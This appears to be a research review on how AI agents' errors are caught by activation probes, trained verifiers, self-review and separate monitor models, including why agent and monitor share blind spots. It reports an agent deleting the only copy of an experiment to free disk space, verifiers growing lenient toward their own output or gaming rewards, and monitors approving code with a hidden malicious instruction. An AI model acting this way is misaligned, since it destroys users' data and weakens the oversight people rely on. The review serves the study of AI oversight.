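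| Highest weighted average in any 10 tokens | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% |

Averaging over a long text dilutes a signal that appears in only a few tokens. A 50-token request in a 500,000-token prompt gets one ten-thousandth of the weight in a simple average. An error probe that averaged over a long agent run could miss a single wrong step for the same reason.

Training on long prompts solved the problem but cost 22 times as much. Using the highest score from any short stretch of the prompt worked nearly as well without the added cost. But taking a maximum can cause many more false alarms, because a longer prompt has more places where the score might be high. One version that took the maximum over single tokens caught every long attack but also flagged 44% of long harmless prompts.

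Even the best designs were still vulnerable to disguised requests. The probe in the last row missed 42% of attacks that another model had rewritten as stories. Kramár and colleagues got better results by sending uncertain cases, only about 8% of prompts, to a language model.

### Updated models

Developers often change a model after training a probe on it. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, tested safety probes on two small models after various updates. Compressing a model by storing its numbers less precisely lowered a probe's AUROC by 0.05 or more in at most 3.3% of cases, while further training did so in 43 to 54%. The information usually survived in a slightly different form, and Duan could repair the probes without new labels by mapping the new activations onto the old ones.

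A probe can fail seriously even when its AUROC is stable. Suppose an update raises all the scores of the made-up probe from the start of this report by 0.15. The ranking of the ten steps stays the same, so the AUROC is still 0.88. But at a threshold of 0.5, the probe now flags two of the five correct steps instead of one.

Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, found this in real updates to public models. They set each probe's threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts and left it unchanged. After one update, the false-alarm rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12%, while no probe's AUROC changed by more than 0.0058 in any of their 18 main comparisons. In an agent that takes 20 steps per run, a similar change would raise false alarms from one every five runs to three per run.

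Resetting the threshold on a stored set of harmless prompts fixed the false-alarm rate. An agent's developer could do the same with a stored set of correct steps. Shire and Kim tested probes for harmful prompts, but they cite a study that found much the same pattern in probes for a vision-language model's own errors. In that study, the probes' rankings survived further training, but their probabilities drifted.

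Drift can be much worse while a model is still learning. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) reports that probes fell to near chance within 1,500 further training steps. An agent that keeps learning while in use would need its monitor checked regularly.

### The limit of model size

Most studies of error probes use open models far smaller than the leading systems, because outside researchers can't read the activations of a closed model. Subhnil and colleagues used models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, Kirin's had 2.6 billion, and those in *CLUE* had between 1.5 and 8 billion. The Gemini probes show that monitoring activations is practical in a large commercial system, but not how well those activations reveal the system's own mistakes.

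The few results from larger open models don't show a clear trend. Yuan and colleagues tested five sizes of Qwen2.5, from 3 to 72 billion parameters, on 100 mathematics problems. The AUROC was 0.95 for the 3B model, 0.67 for 7B, 0.76 for 14B, 0.96 for 32B and 0.98 for 72B. The 72B result is hard to interpret because that model solved only 33% of the problems, while the 7B model solved 62%, and a larger model from the same family should normally do better. If many of the 72B model's answers failed because they were cut off or badly formatted, the probe could have scored well by recognising those failures instead of faulty reasoning.

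## Can a trained critic or verifier do the checking?

A probe can only read what the actor's network has already computed, and much of that may concern how hard the problem is. A trained verifier does further computation of its own, and its developers adjust its weights to make its verdicts match known results. Training has made small models much better at checking mathematics. On long agent runs, however, even large general-purpose models have trouble finding the step where the first error occurred.

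### Four designs

A final-answer verifier gives a whole solution one score. *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (2021) describes an early example. Researchers collect many solutions from the actor, label each by whether its final answer is right, and train a language model to predict the label from the solution's text. In use, the actor writes several solutions and the system keeps the one with the highest score. The training labels don't distinguish a sound solution from one that reached the right answer by luck.

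A process reward model scores every step. *Multi-step Problem Solving Through a Verifier* (2024) describes training the model to predict a score at the last token of each step. People often provide the training labels. According to *AutoPRM* (2024), annotators find the first serious error, then label everything before it correct and everything after it incorrect. Under this rule, the wrong total at step 3 of the travel budget causes every later step to be labeled incorrect, even a correct addition at step 12. A cheaper method is to count successful continuations from each step, as Subhnil and colleagues did.

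A generative verifier writes a critique before it gives its verdict. *Generative Verifiers* (2024) treats checking as ordinary text prediction, so the verifier can redo a sum in writing instead of immediately producing a score. *Crossing the Reward Bridge* (2025) adds that the critique gives reasons for the verdict, which an agent could use to correct its work.

The critique head in *Learning When Diffusion Language Models Should Regenerate* (2026) shares the network of a model that fills in text block by block. After each block, it computes

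score = sigmoid(MLP(average of h))

Here h is the final-layer activations at each position in the response, and MLP is a small two-layer network. The researchers also trained an adapter, a set of small changes to the main network's weights that apply only during checking. Together, the head and adapter increase the number of weights by about 1%.

What a head learns depends on its labels. *Verification-Aware Training for Speculative Decoding* (2026) adds a one-layer head to a small model that drafts text for a larger one. Training updates the head and the small model together, so it also changes the activations that the head reads. But the labels record whether the larger model would accept each drafted token, which it can do even when the text is false.

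### Combining the scores of several steps

To choose between two solutions, a process reward model has to turn several step scores into one. Suppose an agent has drafted two travel budgets, and the model estimates the probability that each step is right:

| Budget | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Minimum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.51 |
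| B | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.41 |

The minimum favours budget B, and the product favours budget A. *Uncertainty-Aware Step-wise Verification with Generative Reward Models* (2025) uses the product, which is the probability that every step is right if errors at different steps are independent. But if all four steps of budget B rely on the same doubtful exchange rate, they are probably all right or all wrong together, and the probability that the whole budget is right is 0.80, the minimum.

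The product also penalises long solutions. Twenty steps that each score 0.95 have a product of 0.36, lower than budget B's, even though each step scores higher than any step in B. The minimum, by contrast, ignores how many steps are doubtful. For an agent that takes hundreds of steps, the choice of rule could matter as much as the quality of the scores.

### When is checking easier than producing?

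A verifier helps most when checking an answer is easier than producing one. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) uses the example of a Hamiltonian cycle, a round trip that visits every point in a network exactly once. A proposed route is easy to check by following it, but no one knows a fast general method for finding one.

Producing an answer can also be easier than checking one, especially when a question has many right answers. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) gives an example with graphs, which are networks of points and links. A model asked to draw two graphs with different structures can give one of them more links. But if another model's two graphs have the same number of links, a checker may have to try many ways of matching up their points to find out whether the structures differ.

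When a question has only one right answer, a checker can solve it again and compare the results. *S²R* (2025) found that existing models tend to check this way. Checking is then as hard as solving, so a model that can't solve the problem can't check the answer either. *S²R* therefore also trained models on checks that don't re-solve the problem. In the travel budget, a check like this could round 327 to 330 and 471 to 470, estimate a total of about 800, and suspect that 898 is wrong without computing the exact sum.

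It is less clear whether checking is easier than producing for factual questions. *The Future of Facts* (2026) cites a study in which a model was no better at checking answers than at producing them on one set of factual questions, but it attributes this to the model's heavy training on those facts. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) argues that judging creative work is easier than producing it but only approximate, so choosing the highest-rated draft raises the expected quality without guaranteeing a good result.

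When someone can write a test for the task, ordinary software often checks the result better than a language model does. In *OpenComputer* (2026), people judged 120 completed computer tasks. Hard-coded checks matched their judgments on 113, while a language model given the agent's actions and screenshots matched them on 95.

### Early attempts at self-correction

Researchers were at first optimistic that a language model could review its own answer and improve it. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested this by having models answer a question, look for problems in the answer, and answer again. The table shows the share of right answers. In the last column, the researchers used the known answers to stop the process as soon as the model was right.

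| Model and questions | First answer | After one review | After two reviews | Stopped when right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, school mathematics | 75.9% | 75.1% | 74.7% | 84.3% |
| GPT-4, school mathematics | 95.5% | 91.5% | 89.0% | 97.5% |
| GPT-3.5, common sense | 75.8% | 38.1% | 41.8% | 89.7% |
| GPT-4, common sense | 82.0% | 79.5% | 80.0% | 85.5% |

The reviews made the answers worse unless something outside the model stopped it from changing the right ones. Some earlier studies reported gains because they used the known answers to do this. The common-sense questions were multiple choice, so a model that keeps changing its answer until it is right will also gain from luck.

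GPT-4 answered only 200 questions of each kind, so its fall from 95.5% to 89.0% is a difference of 13 questions and is less convincing than the larger falls. Huang, Chen and colleagues think that asking a model to find problems can itself make it less likely to give a good answer.

They also compared methods that use equal numbers of answers. Copies of GPT-3.5 that debated with each other reached 83.0% on the mathematics questions after producing nine answers, while a majority vote of nine answers reached 88.2%. These models are long out of date, but the comparison is still a good test of any checking method, because the computation used for checking could instead produce more attempts.

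### Training models to check themselves

Since 2025, researchers have used reinforcement learning to train models directly to check answers. A model judges an answer and receives a reward if its verdict is right. *Trust, But Verify* (2025) trains a model to solve problems and check its own solutions in a single process.

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, separated the two skills. They trained some copies of three small Qwen2.5 models only to solve mathematics problems and others only to judge their own solutions. For the second group, they used equal numbers of right and wrong solutions, so a model couldn't earn a high reward by approving everything. They then tested all the copies on judging another model's solutions and on solving six sets of problems:

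| Model size (parameters) | Judging: no extra training | Judging: trained to solve | Judging: trained to check | Solving: trained to solve | Solving: trained to check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 45.6% | 46.0% | 62.3% | 20.2% | 21.7% |
| 3 billion | 59.8% | 55.2% | 65.7% | 28.5% | 29.5% |
| 7 billion | 64.5% | 68.8% | 69.5% | 38.9% | 38.4% |

Models trained only in checking could solve about as many problems as those trained in solving, and they wrote less. The 7-billion-parameter model used about a quarter as many tokens, perhaps because it used fewer on checks that changed nothing. But it did worse on some hard competition problems, scoring 11.7% on one set compared with 18.1% for the copy trained to solve.

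Chen and colleagues conclude that training a model to solve problems doesn't improve its checking. Their results support this for the two smaller models, but in the largest, training on solving raised checking accuracy by 4.4 points, nearly as much as the 5.0 points from training on checking. The difference between the two kinds of training may therefore shrink in larger models. These experiments covered only mathematics.

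Training that alternated between periods of solving and checking gave average solving scores of 22.7%, 29.4% and 40.3% for the three model sizes. These were the best results for the smallest and largest models, and practically equal to training on checking alone for the middle one. A verdict on each answer can also help a model choose among several attempts. For the smallest model, adding verdicts to a majority vote raised the score by 0 to 3.4 points on four sets of problems. The 3.4-point gain came from a competition with only 30 problems, so it amounts to one more problem solved.

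*Soft-SVeRL* (2026) reports that when one network is trained as both actor and verifier, the verifier can become lenient towards the network's own answers, which raises the reward without improving the answers. Countering this with known correct judgments, three votes on each requirement and a penalty for leniency raised the score on a test of following instructions only from 73.89% to 74.77%. Adding recent examples of the actor's own work gave a larger improvement.

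### A checker for the verifier

The most ambitious design is DeepSeekMath-V2, a model that writes mathematical proofs. A proof can reach a true conclusion by faulty reasoning, so comparing final answers isn't enough. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, first had mathematicians score proofs as 1 (complete), 0.5 (sound, with small gaps) or 0 (fatally flawed). They trained a generative verifier to list a proof's problems and predict its score, with a reward of

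1 − |predicted score − mathematician's score|

Under this reward, a verifier that gave a bad proof the right score received full reward even if it had invented the flaws it listed. Shao and colleagues therefore trained a meta-verifier, a second checker that judges whether the listed flaws exist and justify the score. They multiplied the original reward by the meta-verifier's rating. The average rating of the verifier's critiques rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while its scores stayed as accurate as before. The meta-verifier supplied both the training signal and this measurement, so mathematicians rating the critiques might have found a smaller improvement.

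The proof writer, or generator, also had to learn to check itself. When the researchers asked it to write and assess a proof in one go, it tended to call the proof correct even if the separate verifier could easily find flaws. They therefore rewarded it for both tasks:

reward = 0.76 × s + 0.24 × (1 − |s′ − s|) × m

Here s is the verifier's score for the proof, s′ is the generator's own score, and m is the rating of the generator's self-assessment. If the generator writes a hopeless proof (s = 0) and rates it as perfect, the reward is 0. If it instead gives the proof a zero and explains the flaws accurately, the reward is 0.24. A correct proof with an accurate assessment gets a reward of 1, so training rewards the generator for reporting flaws accurately, but rewards it more for fixing them first.

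As the generator improved, its mistakes became harder to find, so the researchers ran the verifier many times on each new proof and had the meta-verifier check the reported flaws. If enough confirmed critiques agreed on the lowest score, that score became the proof's label. If no run found a genuine flaw, the proof counted as correct. This procedure entirely replaced the mathematicians in the last two rounds of training.

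For the hardest contest problems, the system started with 64 proofs and wrote 64 critiques of each. It then revised the best proofs until one passed all 64 checks, for at most 16 rounds. Expert graders judged that it solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and gave it 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition for undergraduates, where the best human score was 90.

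The expert grades are strong evidence that the whole system works, but they don't separate the effect of honest self-assessment from the effect of the enormous number of attempts. The generator usually identified real flaws in the proofs it couldn't complete, whereas the models of 2023 often replaced right answers with wrong ones. This difference suggests that poor self-checking was partly due to a lack of training, but it doesn't establish that an agent could check its own work as well on a task without clear standards of proof.

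### Checking agents that use tools

Unlike a step in a proof, an agent's step can be valid and still harm its goal. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that ran out of disk space while building a software project. It deleted the largest directory it could find, which freed enough space to finish. The run passed the automatic test, but the directory had held the only copy of an experiment that had taken weeks.

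The researchers collected 2,518 agent runs in software engineering, terminal use, and science. Annotators marked the first mistake in each run, judging each step only by what the agent knew at the time. In software engineering, the next step was wrong 40% of the time after a wrong step and 3% of the time after a correct one. For terminal tasks, the figures were 58% and 5%. In 84% of failed software engineering and terminal runs, the last step looked correct, so a verifier that examined only the end of a run would usually miss the problem.

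Six general-purpose models then tried to find the first mistake in failed runs. The table shows three of them, all of which their developers have since replaced:

| Model | Software: exact step | Software: within three steps | Terminal: exact step | Terminal: within three steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 26.8% | 45.8% | 29.9% | 53.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 21.9% | 48.7% | 32.3% | 53.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 7.2% | 17.3% | 24.6% | 41.9% |

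Even deciding whether a software run had failed was difficult. GPT-5.5 caught 82% of the failed runs but, judging from its precision, also flagged about 55% of the successful ones. Claude Opus 4.6 caught 32% of the failed runs and flagged about 17% of the successful ones. Their sensitivities (d') were therefore about 0.8 and 0.5, well below Gemma's 1.67 on its own trivia answers. Both models could read the whole run, including the consequences of each step, which a monitor working during the run could not do.

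Rahman and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter verifier, Scout, to label each step. Because most steps are correct, a poorly designed reward would train a verifier to approve everything. For example, in a run with 18 correct steps and two wrong ones, a verifier that approves all 20 is right about 100% of the correct steps and 0% of the wrong ones. Averaging these shares would give it 50%. The researchers multiplied them instead, which gives it zero. A verifier that catches one of the two errors but wrongly flags two correct steps gets 16/18 × 1/2 = 0.44.

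Scout reportedly locates first mistakes better than the much larger models. Using it to help choose among several complete runs, instead of making a single attempt, raised success from 81.8% to 90.2% on terminal tasks, from 75.6% to 78.0% on software tasks, and from 50.1% to 53.2% on science tasks, a field absent from its training. Most of its training runs came from terminal tasks, where the gain was largest. But choosing the best finished run can't restore a deleted directory. To prevent such damage, an agent would have to consult the verifier before acting.

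In *AgentProcessBench*, Fan, Ye and colleagues (2026) tested 20 models on shorter runs. People labeled 8,509 steps as helpful (+1), neutral (0) or harmful (−1). A harmful step could be as simple as accepting a customer's claim without looking it up. The neutral label covered reasonable exploration, such as opening a valid web address that turned out not to work. The best model, a version of Gemini 3 Flash, agreed with people on 81.6% of steps and got the first error right in 65.8% of runs. The second figure isn't comparable with Rahman and colleagues' results because it includes error-free runs, which count as right if the model flags nothing.

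The models approved too many steps and had the most trouble with neutral ones, whose value may become clear only later. Their verdicts could still be useful. When the best verifier chose among eight attempts at each research task, it scored 64.2%, compared with 49.1% for a majority vote. Every score is a multiple of 1/53, so the test probably had 53 tasks and the best verifier got eight more right than the vote did. Weaker verifiers either did no better than the vote or beat it by only one task.

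Skill at checking mathematics doesn't carry over well to tool use. *ToolPRMBench* (Li, Yao and colleagues, 2026) tests whether verifiers can pick a correct action over a plausible wrong one. In one case, a user wanted files copied into a backup folder. The copying tool worked only within the current folder, so the correct action was to change folders first, and the wrong one was to copy the files directly. Three process reward models for mathematics chose correctly 51 to 53% of the time, about the same as guessing. A 4-billion-parameter verifier trained on tool use scored 78.6%, compared with 75.1% for the best commercial model, Claude 4.5 Haiku.

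That comparison overstates the small verifier's advantage, which came entirely from one of the four sources of test cases, and that source had also supplied some of its training data. On that source, the verifier scored 86.4%, while the commercial models scored 41 to 46%, below chance. On the two sources absent from its training, it scored 84.7% and 73.3%, compared with 91.5% and 93.0% for Claude 4.5 Haiku. Specialised training clearly helps, but the result doesn't show that a small verifier is generally better than a large model.

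Li and colleagues also used verifiers to choose among eight attempts at a task. Verifiers that scored below 50% on the action test often made the agent perform worse than it did without a verifier. Using step scores as training rewards is even riskier because an agent can learn to exploit the scorer's faults, as *VeriGate* (2026) notes.

### A shared head, a second pass or a separate model?

The designs differ in what they can use and how much extra work they need:

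| Design | Information available | Extra work while the agent runs |
|---|---|---|
| Critique head on existing activations | The actor's internal state | Almost none |
| Critique head with an adapter | Activations recomputed for checking | Another pass through the network, but no writing |
| Second pass by the same model | The written work, plus any further reasoning | Reading the work and writing a critique |
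| Separate verifier | The written work, plus knowledge from different training | Storing and running another model |

Using the diffusion model's critique head means running the network again, even though the head adds only 1% more weights. The adapter changes the network's activations, so the system can't reuse the ones it computed while writing. A head without an adapter avoids the extra run, but it has to work with activations that may not be well suited to checking.

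A second pass by the actor can take a lot of computation, as DeepSeekMath-V2's thousands of critiques show, but a separate verifier can be much smaller than the actor. Since the computation for each token grows roughly with the number of parameters, a 4-billion-parameter verifier could read a run with about an eighth of the computation a 32-billion-parameter actor would need to reread it. Long runs are still difficult for any model to read. *SWE-Critix* (2026) cites coding tasks whose runs take 53 to 532 turns and contain millions of tokens on average, while Scout's training allowed for only 128,000. *SWE-VERIFIER* (2026) limits the computation with a gate that decides at each step whether to compare several possible actions or carry out the agent's first choice.

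The design closest to human monitoring is a second pass by the same model, especially one trained like DeepSeekMath-V2. People keep processing a stimulus after they respond, and a slower evaluation follows. DeepSeekMath-V2's generator likewise finishes a proof, continues to reason about it, and then grades it. A critique head does no further reasoning, so it is more like the early brain signal that can occur without awareness of an error. A system that used a critique head to flag possible errors quickly and a written review to decide what to do about them would resemble human monitoring more closely than either alone.

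A separate verifier is more like a colleague who checks the budget, so it resembles human performance monitoring least. That is a poor reason to reject it, because Scout, a separate model, produced some of the clearest gains on long agent runs.

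## Why do the agent and its monitor miss the same errors?

An agent and its monitor miss the same errors when the cause of the agent's mistake also affects the monitor. For example, a model that mistakes Sydney for Australia's capital may book a flight there for a user who asked to visit the capital, and then approve the booking.

An agent and its monitor miss the same errors when a single cause impairs both, which is called a common-mode failure. This happens in people too. Alcohol, for instance, makes mistakes more likely and also weakens the brain's early response to them. A language model that checks itself is an extreme case, because the actor and the monitor share every weight. A different model used as the monitor may still have learned the same false belief from similar text.

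### The cost of shared errors

Suppose two checks each miss a share m of errors. The correlation between their misses, φ, is 0 if the misses are independent and 1 if the checks miss exactly the same errors. The share of errors that both miss is

both miss = m² + φm(1 − m)

The first term is the overlap that chance alone would produce, and the second is the extra overlap from shared causes. The table shows the result for two checks that each catch 80% of errors on their own, so m is 0.2:

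| Correlation (φ) | Errors that both miss | Share of the first check's misses that the second catches |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4% | 80% |
| 0.5 | 12% | 40% |
| 1 | 20% | 0% |

Correlation matters even more when the checks are good. If each check misses 2% of errors, 0.04% of errors get past both when φ is 0 and about 1% when φ is 0.5. That is about 25 times as many, whereas the same change in φ only triples the joint misses in the table.

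### When a model checks its own work

*Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) compared how models respond to the same error in a user's message and in their own reply. In the paper's example, the user asked for 1 + 1 and said the answer was 3, and the model corrected the user. When Tsui instead put "The answer is 3" into the model's own reply and let it continue, the model ended the reply without correcting the error.

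Tsui measured the difference as

blind spot = 1 − (accuracy after its own error ÷ accuracy after the user's error)

Fourteen models without extended reasoning were, on average, 64.5% less likely to recover from an error in their own replies than from the same error in a user's message. This drop is called the model's blind spot. For example, a model that recovers from 60% of the errors in users' messages but only 21% of the same errors in its own replies has a blind spot of 65%. The errors tested ranged from trivial sums to flawed solutions of mathematics problems, and the models often had the knowledge to fix them but didn't use it.

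Training seems to be part of the cause. In most of the ordinary training datasets that Tsui examined, the typical example contained no words that mark a correction, such as "Wait" or "However". In two datasets of reasoning models' output, the typical example contained 30 and 170 of them, respectively. Fine-tuning a small Llama model on 5,306 examples from one of these two datasets reduced its blind spot by 76%. Reasoning models had little or no blind spot. Adding "Wait" after the error reduced the other models' average blind spot by 89.3%.

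However, the two positions differ in more than who made the error, because a user's message calls for a reply, whereas a model that has just completed an answer can stop. Tsui acknowledges that the design can't separate these influences. The "Wait" test also included only wrong answers. Adding the word after right answers might make some of them wrong, as asking GPT-4 to review its work did in 2023.

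A monitor usually has to approve or block an action, not continue an answer. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, tested this kind of judgment in ten models. They asked each model to rate an action either in a new conversation, where the action appeared in the user's message, or as a follow-up to producing it. When GPT-5 rated its own repairs to software, its ratings separated working repairs from failed ones with these AUROCs:

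| When GPT-5 gave the rating | AUROC |
|---|---|
| In a new conversation | 0.99 |
| In its next turn | 0.92 |
| In the same reply as the repair | 0.89 |

Ratings rose more for failed repairs than for working ones, so the bias was greatest where a monitor is most needed. In another test, monitors were up to five times as likely to approve code that carried out a malicious instruction hidden in the files.

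Telling the model who wrote the code typically changed its average rating by less than half a point out of ten, so the bias depends on the code's place in the conversation. The bias also largely disappeared when one model rated another's code. For example, Claude Sonnet 4 rated GPT-5's repairs with an AUROC of 0.99 in both follow-up formats. A developer who tests a monitor only on other models' work could therefore miss the problem. More reasoning seems to remove Tsui's blind spot but didn't reliably reduce this bias, so the two effects may have different causes.

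### Preference for a model's own answers

Models also tend to favour their own answers when they compare several. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) had models rank answers to medical questions, and every model placed its own answer higher than the other judges did. Even Qwen did this, though its answers came first in fewer than 1% of judgments. Hiding the models' names made little difference.

How strongly a model favors its own answers varies by model and task. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), one small Gemma model overrated its own answers by nearly 11 points on a medical test, while Llama models showed no strong preference. The bias was smaller for criteria that are easier to verify, such as whether an answer followed an instruction.

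Much of a judge's apparent favouritism towards its own answers may be uncertainty. A judge that can't tell which of two answers is right will often choose its own wrong one by chance. In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) therefore repeated four earlier studies and added a baseline. For each question a judge had got wrong, they replaced its answer with another model's wrong answer and measured how often the judge chose it. Only 10.4% of the original preference remained after they subtracted this baseline.

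The remainder was uneven, as these results on multiple-choice questions show:

| Judge | Average probability of choosing its own wrong answer | Excess over other models' wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 35.5% | 0.3 points |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 62.0% | 19.3 points |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 65.4% | 23.3 points |

These figures come from only 50 to 145 questions per judge, but larger models also tended to show more genuine self-preference in other tests. The other 90% of the effect is still a problem for an agent, because a monitor that can't recognise a wrong answer may approve it regardless of which model wrote it.

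### Different models, same mistakes

Using another model as the monitor avoids self-preference, but the two models may still make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong. Across 71 models on one public leaderboard, the two answers matched 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random choices among the three wrong options. Across 349 models on another leaderboard, the figures were 42% and 13%. A Google model and one from the company Writer, with no publicly known connection, agreed on 99.87% of the questions they both got wrong.

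Models from the same company agreed more, but so did pairs of accurate models from different companies. Some of the agreement may come from mistakes in the answer key, since two models that both gave the true answer would count as sharing an error. Some wrong options are also more tempting than others, but those are the errors a monitor needs to catch. Kim and colleagues found that judges overrated less accurate models because they marked shared mistakes as correct.

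Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, adjusted for the fact that accurate models agree often simply by being right:

similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Two models that are each right on 90% of yes-or-no questions would agree on 82% of them by chance, because both would be right on 81% and both wrong on 1%. If they actually agree on 91%, which is halfway between 82% and 100%, their similarity is 0.5. The full measure also uses the probabilities that the models assign to each option. Among 130 models, the more accurate ones made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different developers.

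The researchers then had nine models judge the answers of 39 others without an answer key. The judges gave higher scores to models that were similar to themselves, even after allowing for accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's. But on a multiple-choice version of the test, the smaller Qwen scored 41% and Llama 51%. This is a correlation, so it doesn't prove that similarity caused the higher scores.

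More recent models show the same problem. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026), GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 each picked the better of two responses 91 to 93% of the time, but their errors had an average correlation (φ) of 0.56. Two independent judges that are each wrong 8% of the time would both be wrong in 0.64% of cases. With φ at 0.56, the formula gives about 4.8%, or 7.4 times as many, which is close to the measured 7.7 times.

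Longer tasks can produce shared errors too. In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 people independently write the same missile-defence program and found that the programs often failed on the same inputs. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents. They ran 48 programs, written by agents using models from several developers, on a million random inputs. Two or more programs failed on 429 of these inputs, compared with the 115 expected if the programs had failed independently.

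Many of these programs contained the same geometrical mistake. The task called for the smallest circle that encloses three points, but the agents calculated the circle that passes through all three, which can be larger. Changing the agent or the programming language didn't remove the problem.

Taking a majority vote of three programs still reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131. But one program failed 10,469 times, while the other 47 averaged only about 173 failures, so much of the gain came from outvoting that one program. The worst groups of three failed on 419 inputs.

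More encouragingly, *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) found that the errors of three leading models overlapped by only 16.1% when they graded research tasks and 20.6% when they graded coding tasks. GPT-5.4, for example, often treated optional conditions in coding tasks as requirements. But low overlap doesn't prove that models err independently, because two judges that each err independently on 10% of cases would share only about 5% of their combined errors.

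### Missing knowledge or unused knowledge?

A monitor may miss an error because the model lacks the knowledge to recognise it, or because something about the situation keeps the model from using that knowledge. One way to tell is to show the same model the error in a new conversation, as somebody else's work. If the model now catches the error, it already had the knowledge, and a better prompt or training on corrections may help. If it still approves the error, it probably needs outside information. As in the second-order model of human confidence, judging the same evidence again can't reveal that the evidence was misleading.

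Tsui also ran this test on mistakes that models had made naturally, and the models caught only 4.3 to 10.8% of them. These mistakes were probably harder to catch, because the model had already missed them once. The 64.5% blind spot came from errors that Tsui or others had selected or planted, many of which the models could easily recognise. The share of natural mistakes they caught is a minimum for the knowledge they had but didn't use, because a different prompt might have revealed more.

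GPT-5's AUROC of 0.99 on its own repairs is compatible with this result because the two tests measure different things. Tsui required the model to reach the right answer, while GPT-5 only had to rate failed repairs lower. It could have done this partly by recognising which software problems were hard, as some probes do. The low figure in Tsui's test and the small self-preference that Roytburg and colleagues found both suggest that models miss many natural errors because they lack the knowledge to notice them. Framing may matter more for errors that the model can easily recognise, such as a dangerous command.

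### What makes a check more independent?

Each way of making a check more independent deals with different causes of shared error:

| Source of independence | What it can help check | What it can't check |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh context | Errors that the model can recognise but overlooks in its own work | False beliefs that it holds in every conversation |
| Different training data | Facts or skills missing from the agent's training | Errors common to both sets of data |
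| A different model | Mistakes peculiar to the agent's model | Mistakes that most models make |
| Tool results | Facts that the tool can look up or calculate | Whether the agent asked the right question |
| Executable tests | How a program behaves on chosen inputs | Other inputs, or a misunderstood requirement |
| A formal proof checker | Whether a conclusion follows from stated assumptions | Whether those assumptions match the user's problem |

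Reviewing the work in a new conversation is the easiest remedy, but its benefit is uncertain. It fully avoided the bias in Khullar and colleagues' tests because they defined the bias by comparison with a new conversation. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, found no clear benefit in a smaller experiment. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 30 programs, tutorials and talks, each with five planted errors. The model's reviews scored 28.6% in a new session and 27.1% in the original one, on a measure that combines finding errors with avoiding false alarms. A second review in the original session lowered the score to 21.7%.

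A reviewer working in a new conversation still needs enough information to judge the work. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026), a judge that was given the user's request but not the constraints did nearly as much damage as one that wasn't given the task at all. A reviewer of the travel budget needs the client's spending limit, even if it doesn't need the agent's explanation of how it reached the total.

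Song also tested whether using a second model catches more errors. One fresh review by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 together found 56.7% of the planted errors, compared with 42.7% for two by Claude. Two reviews by GPT-5.4 did almost as well as the mixed pair, so GPT-5.4's skill may explain much of the gain. Both models missed 65 of the 150 errors, whereas they would have both missed about 54 if their misses were independent. The exact percentages are uncertain because Song used software to match the reviews to the errors, and because the results varied considerably between runs.

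Models from different developers can still make the same errors. In one experiment, *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) measured an error similarity of 0.78 between a Qwen model and a Gemma model, but only 0.52 between two Qwen models of different sizes. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of a different kind of judging model. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), errors in rough numerical estimates had a correlation of 0.906 between two attempts by one model and 0.591 between different models, so switching models made the errors less correlated but still far from independent.

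A weaker model's errors may be more independent without making it more useful. Hossain and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.07 between the errors of leading models and those of small open ones, but the small models were right only 66% of the time. A vote of six leading and five small models was right in 91.5% of cases, compared with 93.3% for GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 alone.

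Tools provide evidence that doesn't depend on a model's beliefs, but the model still has to choose the right tool and interpret the result. In *Hallucinations on the Board* (2026), models used chess software to check written comments on games. In the disagreements the paper examined, the software gave correct evidence, but the judging model ran the wrong check or misread the result. Similarly, an agent asked to book a flight to Australia's capital could confirm that its flight goes to Sydney without ever looking up the capital.

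Executable tests have a similar weakness if the agent writes them. *On the risk of coding before testing* (2026) describes how models copy mistakes from their code into the tests for that code. In *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate* (2026), a model mistook a bug for intended behaviour and wrote a test that passes only if the program gives the wrong result. In *Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code* (2026), models wrote tests from faulty code, and only 2.98% of those tests failed on the faulty version and passed on the corrected one.

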